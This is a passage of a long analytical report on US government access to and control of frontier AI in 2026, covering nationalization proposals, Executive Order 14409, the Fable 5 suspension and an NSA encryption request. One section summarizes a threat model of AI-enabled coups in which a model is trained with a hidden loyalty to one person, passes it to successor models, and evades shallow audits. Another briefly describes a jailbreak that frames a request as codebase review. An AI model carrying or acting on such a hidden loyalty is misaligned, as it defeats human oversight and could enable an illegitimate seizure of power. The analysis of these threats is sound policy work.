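| Risk | Light regulation | US national project |
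|---|---|---|
| Humans lose control of AI | High | High |
| Misuse by malicious or careless actors | High | Low |
| War between great powers | Mid | High |
| Lasting authoritarian rule or other bad lock-in | Mid | High |

By these ratings, nationalizing the work would keep models from terrorists but would not address the risk that nobody can control the models. The people inside the project would also have fewer rivals able to check them. Barnett and Scher reject both options and want countries to work together to build the means to halt frontier development.

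### Who would command the models

The main objection to state control is the power it would give to whoever runs the project. A coup normally needs soldiers, civil servants and many other people, and any of them can refuse. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) argues that AI better than the top human experts could make their cooperation unnecessary. A leader could replace staff with AI systems that obey no one else. Someone who controlled training could give a model a secret loyalty, which it could pass on to later models it helped build, including one that an army eventually deployed. A small group could also keep exclusive access to a model far better at hacking and weapons design than anything its opponents had. All of this would require much more capable AI than existed when the report came out in April 2025.

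In the report's main scenario, the US government merges frontier development into "Project Prometheus" in 2030. The project's director, rather than the president, stages a coup after replacing his researchers with loyal AI and building a hidden loyalty to himself into everything the project supplies to the military. The scenario is fictional, so it isn't evidence that this would happen, but it shows that putting a project under the state doesn't determine who will command it.

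A president and a chief executive would be dangerous in different ways. A president already commands the armed forces. He could openly insist that military AI follow his orders, and in an emergency he might get his way before courts or Congress could react, but he does not control how the models are trained. A chief executive does, and could use that control to plant a secret loyalty. Because he has no army, he would have to hack military systems, build weapons of his own without anyone noticing, or wait for the military to adopt his model. A state project would bring the president's authority and the executive's technical control much closer together, and would leave no rival company with the skill to spot a hidden loyalty.

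Aschenbrenner acknowledged that governments abuse power, but argued that American courts, laws and military norms have restrained such abuse for centuries, while the special governance arrangements of AI companies collapsed at their first test. He gives the example of generals who refuse illegal orders, but Forethought's report expects automation to remove that check. The American record, though good evidence about armies of people, is much weaker evidence about an army of machines that obey whoever controls their training.

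A divided arrangement would try to keep any one person from having all of this. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes that the United States and its allies build frontier models in partnership with companies, starting with a pilot project. He thinks this could be more legitimate and less open to misuse than a project run by one state or by big technology companies. Anyone trying to seize the project would need allied governments to agree or would have to deceive them, which is a real obstacle. But a late phase of his plan absorbs the remaining projects, so this arrangement would eliminate outside competitors too. He also admits that building such institutions could take decades, and Aschenbrenner thinks there are only a few years.

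A country could also split power internally, through Hastings-Woodhouse's board or Sanders's commission, but after *Trump v. Slaughter* a president might be able to fire the members of either. Forethought argued in a 2024 note that a government can reverse such checks because they are matters of policy, whereas a company facing competitors has to keep selling useful models to survive. Its coup report therefore recommends that governments avoid a single project unless other risks make one necessary, and that they buy military AI from several suppliers. The drawbacks are slower decisions in a crisis and more places from which to steal a model.

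### When control is a cost

The coup report also recommends more government oversight of AI companies, with technical experts in both the executive and the legislature. Auditors may need to examine a model's internals and training data to find a secret loyalty, and a company that grants only shallow access could hide one. The report's reasoning implies that this access is beneficial but that a merger under state control would probably be harmful. Aschenbrenner expects a state project anyway, so if access grew into one, it would only have come sooner than he predicted.

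Aschenbrenner and Forethought differ less than one might expect about how powerful AI could become. Someone who thinks AI will stay an ordinary product with military uses sees no need for a state project and will count nearly every step beyond inspection as a loss. Aschenbrenner's argument holds only if a short lead is decisive and private companies can't protect that lead even with government help. Forethought doubts the second condition. It also doubts that the restraints on a president would survive once machines did the work of the people who now enforce them. If that doubt is justified, the abilities that make a state project look necessary also make it dangerous.

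Different parts of the argument for state control support different degrees of it. The fear of theft is a reason to vet staff and guard data centres, and the government could help with both without choosing a company's customers or approving its releases. Only the argument about command requires officials to direct development, and it also depends most on who the president is.

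## The case that access can prevent a takeover

Some people who fear state control of AI still want officials to see unreleased models. They argue that a government that knows nothing about the companies' work will learn of a danger suddenly, perhaps from an attack, and so will use the most drastic power it has. Officials who get steady information can, in their view, act earlier and ask for less. They therefore see access as a substitute for control, and disagree with the free-market critics, who consider it a step towards control.

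### The argument from surprise

*Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) states the argument most clearly. It calls on governments to avoid overregulating AI for now, but to spend almost without limit on the information, staff and legal authority they would need to regulate it well. Hiring experts and building secure ways to share information takes years, so a government that waits until the danger is obvious will start too late. It may then react too harshly or get the rules wrong. Winter and Bullock compare the state project that Aschenbrenner predicts to a student's all-nighter before an exam. They argue that better-prepared officials would run such a project better and have more alternatives to starting one in a panic.

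People who make this case assume that a technology this powerful, with large military uses, will inevitably come under some government oversight, so they don't expect even an informed government to leave the companies alone. They therefore claim that access makes control lighter, which is easier to defend than the claim that access prevents control.

Delaney and Acharya wrote that policymakers were "flying blind", and cited nuclear power as a warning. A reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in 1979, and the Chernobyl disaster followed seven years later. The public backlash led to rules so strict that construction of new American plants stalled until 2013. Delaney and Acharya think an AI system that helped a terrorist build a bioweapon could have the same effect on AI, and they want standards in place before that happens, light for basic models and heavier for dangerous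 ones.

The example fits Delaney and Acharya's argument poorly. The federal government had licensed and inspected reactors for years before 1979, so its officials knew something about the industry, but the strict rules came anyway. By Delaney and Acharya's own account, the pressure came from the public.

This is a particular problem when only officials with clearances have access, because they must keep what they learn secret and can't prepare voters or most of Congress for it. When the danger becomes public, everyone else will be as surprised as if nobody in government had known, and perhaps angrier. *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, gives a proposed ban on AI data centres as its example of a "draconian" reaction. Secret briefings would do little to stop such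 a ban if voters were demanding it. The Institute for Progress recommends publishing most of the information it wants from companies and reserving only the most sensitive part for the government.

### What officials would see

The least demanding proposal is a reporting rule. The Biden administration drafted one that would have required developers to tell the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) the results of their safety tests and how they protected their model weights. According to Winter and Bullock, about five companies would each have had to send an email every few months. None of those companies objected to the basic idea, but the government abandoned the rule after Trump revoked the executive order it was based on.

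Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology argued in a 2025 blog post that transparency is a "prerequisite" for responding appropriately to more capable AI. It wanted companies to publish how they intend their models to behave, the evidence that they are managing the risks, and who can use the models' abilities in areas such as hacking and military strategy. More sensitive findings could go to CAISI or BIS, which would pass them to an agency able to reduce the danger and perhaps use the new ability for defence.

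BIS also administers export controls, the power that Commerce Secretary Lutnick used against Anthropic in June 2026. CSET could not have foreseen that, but it shows why it matters which office receives the reports. An office with that power could respond to a report that a model has become good at hacking by cutting off the model's customers, while an advisory office could only make recommendations. CSET's suggestion about defensive use also comes close to what critics fear, that an agency will see an ability and want it.

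Delaney and Acharya want earlier CAISI tests, and would also require companies to tell the government about their most capable internal models and how they use and protect them.

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), published the week Trump signed Executive Order 14409, proposes eventually requiring a CAISI evaluation before the public release of the most capable models. CAISI could recommend changes but not block a release, and if it missed its legal deadline, the developer could go ahead without penalty. The developer would have to publish the findings and say how it had responded. For models that stay inside the company, OpenAI proposes that CAISI-certified private assessors periodically check security, how the company uses its strongest models, and progress towards self-improving AI. They would send their findings to CAISI, so officials might learn a lot about an internal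 model without using it.

The Institute for Progress would give the government the deepest access, by placing CAISI staff inside the companies. Its report responded to a July 2026 letter in which more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support ways to "pace" AI development as AI takes over more of the research. The institute wants CAISI to have at least $84 million a year, more than eight times its reported budget, and a direct line to a senior White House or cabinet official. It notes that neither California's SB 53 nor New York's similar RAISE Act would have required OpenAI to disclose the attack on Hugging Face. The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in July, would require developers to report such incidents within 72 hours.

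This proposal also comes closest to control. CAISI would write guidelines on when AI-run research becomes too risky, and if a company crossed a threshold, officials would consider how to move researchers and computing into safety work, defences or ordinary products. The institute speaks of incentives, doesn't think the government should commit to such a plan yet, and says that any new system should be hard to misuse. But a government that shifts a company's researchers from one project to another is directing development, even if it pays them to move. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in *Import AI 468* (2026) that the recommendations would give countries "more moves they can make on the gameboard". Some of those moves would be gentler than a ban or a seizure, but officials would also have more occasions to intervene.

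### Who would benefit

OpenAI has the most obvious interest in the outcome. Its blueprint would replace state laws on the same risks with one federal law, and federal testers could not block a release or delay it past the deadline. The blueprint would also bar federal agencies from using frontier systems that had not undergone a recognized safety evaluation, which favours companies that can afford one.

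In June 2026, Fatima Faisal Khan of the Institute for Security and Technology marked up the blueprint, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, line by line. She calls its evaluations and audits a "tollbooth" that a startup would meet just as it tried to join the leading companies. CAISI would also develop some of its methods with the companies it measured. Khan thinks the government could hire the people and get the model access to do this work itself, so relying on the companies is a choice made for speed. She also worries that Congress will cancel the state laws before the federal tests exist. If CAISI stays small, developers can wait for the deadline to pass.

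Self-interest doesn't explain everything the companies want. Khan points out that eight days after OpenAI's plan, Anthropic proposed a testing regime in which the government could block or reverse the deployment of a model that failed the tests. A company that wanted only to keep officials weak would not ask for that. Anthropic might still gain, because an approval process that only rich companies can pass would protect them even better than OpenAI's plan.

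The companies' interest in looking open is also a poor guarantee that officials will hear bad news. In September OpenAI promised to remain transparent about its progress towards self-improving AI even if no law required it. But LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* found that OpenAI had not reported an incident in May 2026 involving RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages, and had not said whether it told the EU's AI Office about a breach of an Australian government health portal. The scope of the EU reporting duty is unclear, so OpenAI may not have broken it. Even so, this supports the first step of the argument from surprise, since officials could miss an incident even with a reporting law.

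The think tanks have much less money at stake, but they did not reach their views independently. Acharya, of *The Hidden AI Frontier*, and Saif Khan, a lead author of the Institute for Progress report, both co-wrote CSET's workshop report *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026). The institute's list of what companies should disclose also builds on CSET's work. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among three independent groups would be.

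### Leicht's fatalism

In *Locked Down*, an August 2026 essay, Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, doubts that anything will keep the state away from AI. He writes that modern states took control of organized violence and kept it by absorbing each powerful new technology. Encryption was an exception because it was too hard to control. AI is much easier to control because it depends on large data centres, nervous investors and the government's goodwill. The government also needs the AI companies, both for its lead over rivals and for the stock market, and Leicht expects the companies to accept a great deal of control to stay in the race. He thinks that control could last, because a government could use the best AI to monitor everyone else's chips and models.

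He calls his position "optimistic fatalism". The security risks are real, so he doesn't regard state involvement as bad in itself. He fears that all the power will end up with the intelligence agencies or a few political appointees. He proposes dividing it between intelligence and civilian agencies, between the president and Congress, and between the government and outside organizations.

For Leicht, then, the number of separate institutions that see a model matters more than whether officials see it. If only the NSA tests an internal model, the president hears one account of the danger, from an agency that may want to use the model. If CAISI, a congressional committee and an independent laboratory can also examine it, any of them can dispute the NSA's account.

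By the time he wrote, the administration was moving in the opposite direction. Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75* mentions reports that, days after Trump signed the June order, officials told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations. Outside testers may not be much of a check either. RUSI observes that some have begun to lean towards national security work, and a tester that needs the government's help to access a model will be reluctant to contradict it.

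Windows on Theory's *All Watched Over* (2026) rejects the fatalism. It accepts that AI will become far more intelligent than people, but argues that legislators and institutions can still choose who has access to it. Leicht concedes that the administration often partly reverses its interventions, though he adds that some part usually remains in place. Even if he is right that control is coming, the weaker form of the argument from surprise could still hold, since steady information might make that control less crude.

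### Whether information calms officials

Leicht also gives a reason to think that detailed information won't reassure officials. They will ask whether someone could jailbreak, copy or steal a model, and an honest company can only answer that this is unlikely or would take time. An intelligence officer may find that answer alarming even if the company explains it in detail.

In spring 2026, while NSA staff were testing Anthropic's Mythos, the White House asked the company not to give more customers access, according to Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun*. Officials knew a good deal about the model and still intervened. They feared that it would fall into the wrong hands, and that Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve both more customers and the government. Inspecting the model may have made the government keener to protect its own use of it. But the request was narrow,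 and existing customers kept the model.

The much broader order of June 12 came after Amazon's researchers found a jailbreak, which surprised officials. According to *Fable's Return and Fallout*, the government relaxed the order on June 26, after weeks of negotiation. These episodes fit the argument from surprise fairly well, because officials made a limited request when they were informed, gave a sweeping order when they were surprised, and narrowed it after talking to the company.

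Other explanations fit too. David Sacks, a Trump adviser, says that officials first asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model and that the company refused, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump adviser David Sacks says Anthropic refused to fix Fable 5 jailbreak*. If so, the sweeping order punished that refusal. And if Anthropic's account of the earlier government tests is right, access failed to prevent the surprise, and testers will always miss some jailbreaks.

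The better evidence that access calms governments is the American and British testing that led Anthropic and OpenAI to strengthen their classifiers. Neither government is known to have issued an order afterward.

Dean Ball has a more basic objection to acting early. He told Wiblin in a December 2025 interview that democratic government is "sort of meant to be reactive," responding to the public's impulses. Officials who act on a secret test act before the public has formed a view. They may prevent a disaster, or they may delay a harmless model for reasons that nobody outside can question.

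Access could also make each intervention milder and still increase control overall. Suppose a hypothetical developer builds ten models over several years, each with a worrying problem. Without access, officials hear about two of the problems and suspend each of those models for 60 days, so the developer loses 120 days of sales. With access, officials find all ten problems but ask for only a 15-day delay each time. Each intervention is a quarter as long, but the developer loses 150 days. It loses less time than it would without access only if officials let at least three of the ten models through without a delay. Someone whose main fear is nationalization might still accept the extra 30 days in exchange for a lower chance of a panicked seizure.

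### The record that would settle it

To show that informed governments act more narrowly, researchers would have to record when and how officials learned of each danger, what they demanded, and how many customers lost access to the model and for how long. They could then compare dangers that officials found through access to unreleased models with similarly severe ones that officials learned about from the press or a rival company. If surprise leads governments to act more broadly, dangers found through access should mostly lead to repairs and short delays, and the others to suspensions. The comparison has to account for severity because officials will probably look hardest at the most dangerous models, which would attract the strongest measures anyway.

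The record would also have to include cases in which officials found a problem and asked for nothing. These cases are the best evidence that access calms governments, but they are kept secret, as are the requests that companies granted without telling anyone, which best support the critics. CAISI and the NSA could publish yearly totals of the models they examined, the changes they requested and the delays that followed, without naming the models.

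## What followed early access in the United States in 2026

Neither agency has published such totals. The evidence on what early access led to in 2026 comes from executive orders, company statements and press reports. These sources cover the spring and summer fairly well, but there is much less from after August, when the administration finished its rules for testing models and kept them secret.

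| Date | Event | Degree of control |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Anthropic and OpenAI agree to let the Commerce Department test new models | Seeing, advising |
| May 5, 2026 | Google, Microsoft and xAI sign similar agreements | Seeing, advising |
| June 2 | Trump signs Executive Order 14409 | Seeing, with a say over timing and recipients if the developer joins |
| June 12 | The Commerce Department bars foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic suspends both for everyone | Choosing recipients |
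| June 26 | OpenAI limits the launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request | Delaying release |
| July 17 | CNBC reports that officials now approve the companies' lists of early users | Choosing recipients |
| Early August | The administration completes its testing framework and doesn't publish it | Unknown |
| October 4 | Trump creates the Super Intelligence Force | Advising |
| December 3 | The *New York Times* reports that the NSA asked two companies to pause a line of research | Directing development, if the companies complied |

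### Testing by agreement

Anthropic and OpenAI agreed in 2024 to give the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the Commerce Department agency that includes CAISI, access to their major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that these agreements didn't make the testing public and didn't cover every frontier company.

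Google, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements on May 5, 2026 to give the US government early access to their AI models. According to Engadget's *Google, Microsoft and xAI agree to provide US government with early AI*, the companies would supply models with reduced or disabled safeguards so that CAISI could look for abilities that matter to national security. No reported term of the agreements lets CAISI hold back a release.

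Officials therefore had early access to two leading developers' models for well over a year before they are known to have restricted one. This counts against the simplest version of the critics' argument, that a government will take charge of models once it can look at them. But CAISI is a small civilian office, and the models it saw in 2024 and 2025 were much worse at hacking than later ones. Its record can't show how an intelligence agency would react to a model that it badly wanted or feared.

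The companies that signed in May were also under some pressure. A day earlier, the *New York Times* had reported that the White House was considering a formal review of new models. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* describes the leading companies as cooperating partly to avoid "more draconian steps". At that point, some officials wanted first access to new models but not the power to block them. So the prospect of control was already leading companies to give access, the reverse of the order critics warn about.

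### What the June order provides

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2. The official text, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave agencies 60 days to set up a procedure that works roughly like this:

1. The NSA and other agencies build a classified test of hacking ability and set the threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model".
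2. A developer can ask whether a model it is still building passes the threshold. The NSA's director decides, after consulting several other officials.
3. The developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to other trusted partners.
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together.

The 30 days end when the partners get the model, which may be well before the public does. If a developer planned to give partners a model on September 1, officials could start testing on August 2, and the public might have to wait until October. The order doesn't limit the time between partner access and public release.

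The procedure also suits models that a company plans to release much better than models it plans to keep internal. The access period counts back from a planned release date, which an internal model doesn't have. Its developer could still ask for a designation, but the order doesn't specify what would happen next. An internal model that does AI research could therefore stay outside the preview altogether, unless the unpublished framework covers such models.

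Under one clause, nothing in the section authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. This limit is narrow because it applies only to what officials can do under that section. Another clause preserves agencies' existing legal powers. A third gives nobody a right to enforce the order in court, so a developer that felt forced into the preview could not rely on the word "voluntary" to sue.

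The order gave officials a part in choosing recipients from the start, whereas critics had expected control to grow out of the preview as staff settled in and asked for more. The order offered developers inspection and joint selection of partners as one package, so it is hard to say that the first caused the second. The Congressional Research Service did foresee some growth in the questions officials ask. It expected participating companies to face probing questions about their models' architecture, training data and safety tests, which go well beyond whether a model can hack.

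### Fable 5 goes offline

The Commerce Department acted against Anthropic ten days later without using the new procedure, which the agencies had not finished. Whether export control law allowed the department's letter is a separate question from what led to it.

The letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. Washington time on June 12. Its ban on foreign nationals covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. The letter did not order the general shutdown that followed, as the CADE Project's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* notes. That evening, the programmer Simon Willison ran a script that sent Fable 5 a greeting every minute. His log, published in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (Willison, 2026), shows the model's last reply just before 10 p.m., about four and a half hours after the letter arrived.

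According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and a number of private organizations tried to break Fable 5's safeguards before its launch. Together with Anthropic's staff, they spent thousands of hours on this and found no universal jailbreak. The statement doesn't name the American agency or say that officials approved the launch. The report that Anthropic received assurances comes from Londoño. If he is right, officials went back on their word, but if the government only tested the model, officials may have learned something in June that their testers had missed.

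Officials learned about the bypass from outside the government. Amazon's researchers found it, according to Frazier, although Anthropic's statement doesn't name anyone. As Anthropic understood it, the technique amounted to asking Fable 5 to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws in it. Safeguards struggle with that request because defenders make it every day.

Anthropic disputed how much the bypass mattered, though it did not deny that it worked. It said the demonstration it reviewed had found a few minor, already known vulnerabilities, which other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find without any bypass. It added that every developer's safeguards have such narrow holes, so a government that recalled models over them would stop nearly all new releases. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block an unsafe model, but wanted the process to be set by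 statute and based on technical grounds.

The comparison with GPT-5.5 is the best of these points, because anyone who had the demonstration could check it on a model that was still on sale. The point about minor flaws is weaker, since a test on one codebase doesn't show what the same request would find in another. But the government gave Anthropic only verbal evidence and has published nothing to show that the bypass was worse than the company claimed.

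Officials apparently asked Anthropic to withdraw Fable voluntarily before they issued a legal order. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) cites a Politico report that the administration wanted a voluntary withdrawal and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, resisted. This agrees with David Sacks's account that the company refused to fix the flaw or take the model down. In both accounts the order followed a request and a refusal, though the two sides disagree about whether the refusal was reasonable.

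The controls ended on June 30, eighteen days after the letter. Commerce Secretary Lutnick wrote that the government had spent two weeks working with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests. Anthropic announced that it would let federal authorities test its future frontier models before release and would assign research teams to help avoid government objections to its models. It also said it would work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a shared scale for rating the severity of jailbreaks and a shared plan for responding to them.

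Nobody has published a settlement, so Anthropic may have made these promises to get the controls lifted, or it may have been willing to make them anyway. The company had strong reasons to end the dispute. It was preparing to sell shares to the public, and Bove mentions the risk to that plan if the government could switch off its models at will. Whatever the exact terms, the government got a promise of more access by first using control. Anthropic had already let officials test Fable 5, so its new concession was a standing commitment for later models.

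The letter falls under "choosing recipients" on the scale, but that category understates its effect. The letter removed a product that, by Anthropic's count, had reached hundreds of millions of people.

### GPT-5.6 and the lists of early users

The GPT-5.6 launch went more smoothly. When OpenAI restricted the model to a small group on June 26, it said it had shared the participants' names with the government. According to the Center for American Progress, Axios reported on July 8 that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch. This counts as delaying release, because the public waited at least twelve days for a model that OpenAI had been ready to release.

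By mid-July, officials seem to have gone further. Anthropic had chosen the early users of Mythos through Project Glasswing, and OpenAI had a similar initiative called Daybreak. On July 17, CNBC cited two unnamed people familiar with the matter as saying that both companies' lists of early users now needed government approval under a programme called Gold Eagle. Constantin, who relayed the report, added that the White House still called participation voluntary.

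CNBC's two anonymous sources say OpenAI first told officials who its partners were, and within three weeks was asking officials to approve them. This is the clearest case in the public record of a government asking for a little and then for more, but it depends on those sources being right. The June order had already announced that the government would help select partners, so the surprising part of the sources' account is that officials could reject a partner.

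### Licence or consent

Talks on release standards had begun by early July, according to *US in talks with AI companies over voluntary standards for new models* (Stan, 2026), which cited the *Financial Times*. At the end of the month, Hess (2026), in *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models*, still could not establish how the review would work, which models it would cover or whether companies could really refuse it. An official then told the press that the framework was complete, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The framework presumably answers Hess's questions, but the White House hasn't released it.

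The Center for American Progress argues that the administration now sets the standards a model must meet, decides who gets it early and decides when the public can have it, and that these powers together amount to "de facto licensing". This argument doesn't depend on any single event. The Center concedes that the June action against Anthropic may have been legitimate, and that another administration might have done much the same. It objects to one president holding all this power in secret, without authority from Congress.

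The White House says that taking part is voluntary, and the June order disclaims any licensing requirement. On this account, the companies still decide what to release and when, and they listen to officials because they share the worry about hacking or value the government as a partner and customer.

One way to tell whether early access is voluntary or works as a licence is to see what happens to a company that refuses. Anthropic's is the only publicly known refusal, and the Commerce Department responded with an order. Strictly speaking, the order had nothing to do with the preview, since Fable 5 was already on sale. But a developer deciding whether to grant the next request would hardly care which legal power the government had used.

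The Center's label fits the strongest models of two companies fairly well for June and July, though this would be a mild form of licensing, since both restrictions ended within three weeks. There isn't enough evidence to say whether the label fits the period after August. A company may have refused a request under the finished framework and launched anyway, which would support the White House's position. Several companies may also have quietly held models back. The public would probably not have heard about either.

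### The Super Intelligence Force

On October 4 Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force ("super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI). Clayton is a former Wall Street lawyer and securities regulator with no background in the technology industry. The other leaders are the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the federal personnel office. They answer to the president and his chief of staff, according to the announcement reproduced in AFP's *US Intelligence Chief Jay Clayton To Head Trump's New 'Super Intelligence Force'* (2026). The Commerce Secretary, whose department contains CAISI, is not among the leaders.

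The force counts as advising on the scale of control, since it has no known power to inspect or block a model. Under its charter, as summarized in Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*, it is to review the risks of AI and how the government learns about hacks and other incidents, and to recommend improvements under existing legal authorities. Clayton said it had 120 days to report, which would put the deadline around the start of February 2027.

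But it does change who hears about the models and who gives the advice. Clayton had called AI a "national security issue" and rejected a pause in its development, according to KUNR's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (2026). The Justice Department then set up its own task force to coordinate its criminal and civil cases involving AI. National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* explains that this task force is also the department's main point of contact with Clayton's task force. Prosecutors and intelligence officials will therefore have a regular channel to discuss AI companies, though nothing public indicates that test results pass through that channel.

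Clayton's force grew out of an accord that six companies signed at the White House in late September, promising internal controls and outside review. On December 3, members of the force met with SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic to set deadlines. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that each company promised to set up its own safety-monitoring team and hire an outside auditor by the end of the year. By January 31, 2027, each would have minimum standards for its internal controls and would aim to have an independent board committee check compliance.

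This lets the auditors, rather than the officials, see what the models do. An administration determined to take over the companies would probably have asked to see this itself. But it may have seen no need to ask, since the NSA and CAISI had their own arrangements.

### The encryption request

All the restrictions known up to this point concerned who could have a model or when. The first report of officials trying to steer research inside the companies appeared in December.

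On December 2 the NSA said that leading AI companies had disclosed "recent discoveries" affecting the security of some encryption systems in current use. Anthropic had announced a few days earlier that unreleased Claude models had found a new theoretical method for attacking mathematical problems on which some encryption depends, and that nobody could use the method for a practical attack. The NSA and two other government offices said the threat was not yet immediate or widespread. Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and several other firms publicly backed the NSA's call to move to newer standards. WPXI's *Tech companies back US call to upgrade encryption systems* quotes Matthew Prince, head of the internet company Cloudflare, who confirmed he had been briefed on "something" but couldn't yet give details.

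The next day the *New York Times* reported that the NSA had gone further in private, asking OpenAI and Anthropic some weeks earlier to stop their research on encryption and leave any further work to a small team in close contact with the agency (Faisal, 2026, *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*). Neither the agency nor the companies had confirmed this. The *Financial Times* reported separately that unpublished breakthroughs at the two companies, rather than Anthropic's papers, had prompted the NSA's public warning.

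If these reports are accurate, the episode comes close to the test that could show whether inspection or public alarm leads to control. The work was internal, and the NSA made its request before rumours about the work had spread online, so public panic can't have been the reason. The agency seems to have acted on something the companies told it, and it asked them to change what they were researching and who did the work. This counts as directing development on the scale, a higher degree of control than the June letter reached.

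The companies disclosed their findings themselves, and no report describes officials discovering them by testing a model. Anthropic had published earlier research on weaknesses in encryption, so the NSA could have asked for a pause without knowing about the latest results. It is also not known whether the companies agreed, or whether officials hinted at consequences if they refused.

People who favour access could also cite the request. It was narrow, took no product away from customers, and concerned knowledge that most governments and companies would want to keep from thieves for a while. If officials had not known about the findings, they might have issued an order out of fear after someone published or stole them. The episode therefore supports both the critics' claim that information leads to control and the opposing claim that informed officials ask for less. The request was a higher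 degree of control than the one in June, but it did less visible damage.

### What access contributed

The models' skill at hacking, the quarrel with Anthropic and the government's early access overlapped in 2026. A rough way to separate their effects is to imagine the year without each one in turn.

The summer's events probably would not have happened without Mythos's hacking ability. The administration had spent its first year dismantling its predecessor's safety rules, and Axios traces its change of mind to Mythos, which could find software flaws at great speed. That ability was new in April 2026, whereas the testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI had been in force since 2024.

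By May, GPT-5.5 matched Mythos in hacking ability, according to Axios, yet officials left it on sale, so hacking ability doesn't explain which developers faced restrictions. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic could well be why officials treated Anthropic more harshly. Without it, Fable 5 might have faced only a quiet repair and a few days of limited sales. But the dispute can't explain why OpenAI, which had signed its own contract with the Pentagon, had to delay GPT-5.6. The most likely reasons officials treated GPT-5.6 differently from GPT-5.5 are the executive order and the example they had made of Anthropic.

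If officials had never seen a model early, the June letter would probably still have gone out, because it relied on a bypass that a private company found and on a law that requires no inspection. If anything, the earlier government tests made the letter harder to defend. The delay to GPT-5.6 would probably not have happened in the same way, because officials could not have asked for it before the launch. The encryption request depended most on inside information, since the NSA could hardly have reacted to breakthroughs nobody had told it about.

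On this evidence, early access was not the main cause of state control in 2026. It mostly affected when and how the government intervened, because officials could make requests before a launch instead of having to issue orders afterwards. The exception is research that stays inside the companies, where the government may not have been able to intervene at all without early access, though a single unconfirmed report is weak evidence for that.

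### What outsiders cannot check

The framework was still unpublished on October 13, when Conner (2026) raised questions about it in *The Many Open Questions*. (Conner also wrote the Center for American Progress's article, so both pieces give the same person's view.) He asked which models the framework covers, who has been allowed to read it, and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The last question matters because British testers examined Fable 5 before its launch. If the framework prevented them from examining later models, American officials would have excluded one of the few bodies able to contradict them.

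Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that mainly the large companies have read the rules, while the administration largely left out developers of open models, which anyone can download and run. A coalition from the left and the right has asked for the rules to be published. A small developer can't prepare for a test whose pass mark it hasn't seen, and the threshold would stay classified even if the White House published the rest of the rules.

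Some further gaps bear directly on whether access leads to control:

- how many models the NSA's director has designated as covered;
- whether any developer has declined the preview, and what happened to it;
- which changes or delays officials have asked for since August;
- what evidence Lutnick had when he sent the June letter;
- whether Anthropic's promises were a condition of getting its models back.

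The known cases are also a skewed sample. The public learned of the June letter and the GPT-5.6 delay because Anthropic and OpenAI announced them, and of the partner lists and the encryption request because someone told a reporter. The sample leaves out undisclosed concessions and undisclosed decisions not to act, so it isn't clear in which direction it is skewed.

Congress may find out more after Democrats take control of both chambers in January 2027 and gain the power to hold hearings and issue subpoenas. According to National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?*, senior House Democrats have already asked five frontier companies to report safety incidents to Congress within 48 hours of detecting them. Senator Maria Cantwell, who is in line to chair the Senate Commerce Committee, wants enforceable federal safety standards and independent audits before release. Most bills would need 60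 votes in the Senate, and Trump, who opposes binding safety rules, can veto them. A committee can request the framework without his approval, though the administration could resist handing it over.

Some members of the new majority want far more control than the administration has exercised. Representative Yassamin Ansari called for a pause on advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence the day after the election. MeriTalk's *Democrats Eye Stronger AI Oversight in 120th Congress* reports that Senator-elect Abdul El-Sayed wants an independent agency with enforcement powers like those of the Food and Drug Administration. A pause would direct development at every company at once. The demand for a pause has little to do with classified previews, since almost no voters can have seen an unreleased model. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*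 (2026) cites an exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress.

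## The powers a government holds without inside access

Commerce Secretary Lutnick didn't need an inspection to act against Fable 5. If the government's other powers work the same way, access to unreleased models adds little to what the state can already do. The table lists the main American powers as of early December 2026 and how much control each can give the government.

| Power and status | What officials must assert | Degree of control | Court review | Used on an AI developer? |
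|---|---|---|---|---|
| Export-licence letter (in force) | An unacceptable risk that foreign military intelligence will get the item | Choosing recipients | Narrow | Yes, Anthropic in June 2026 |
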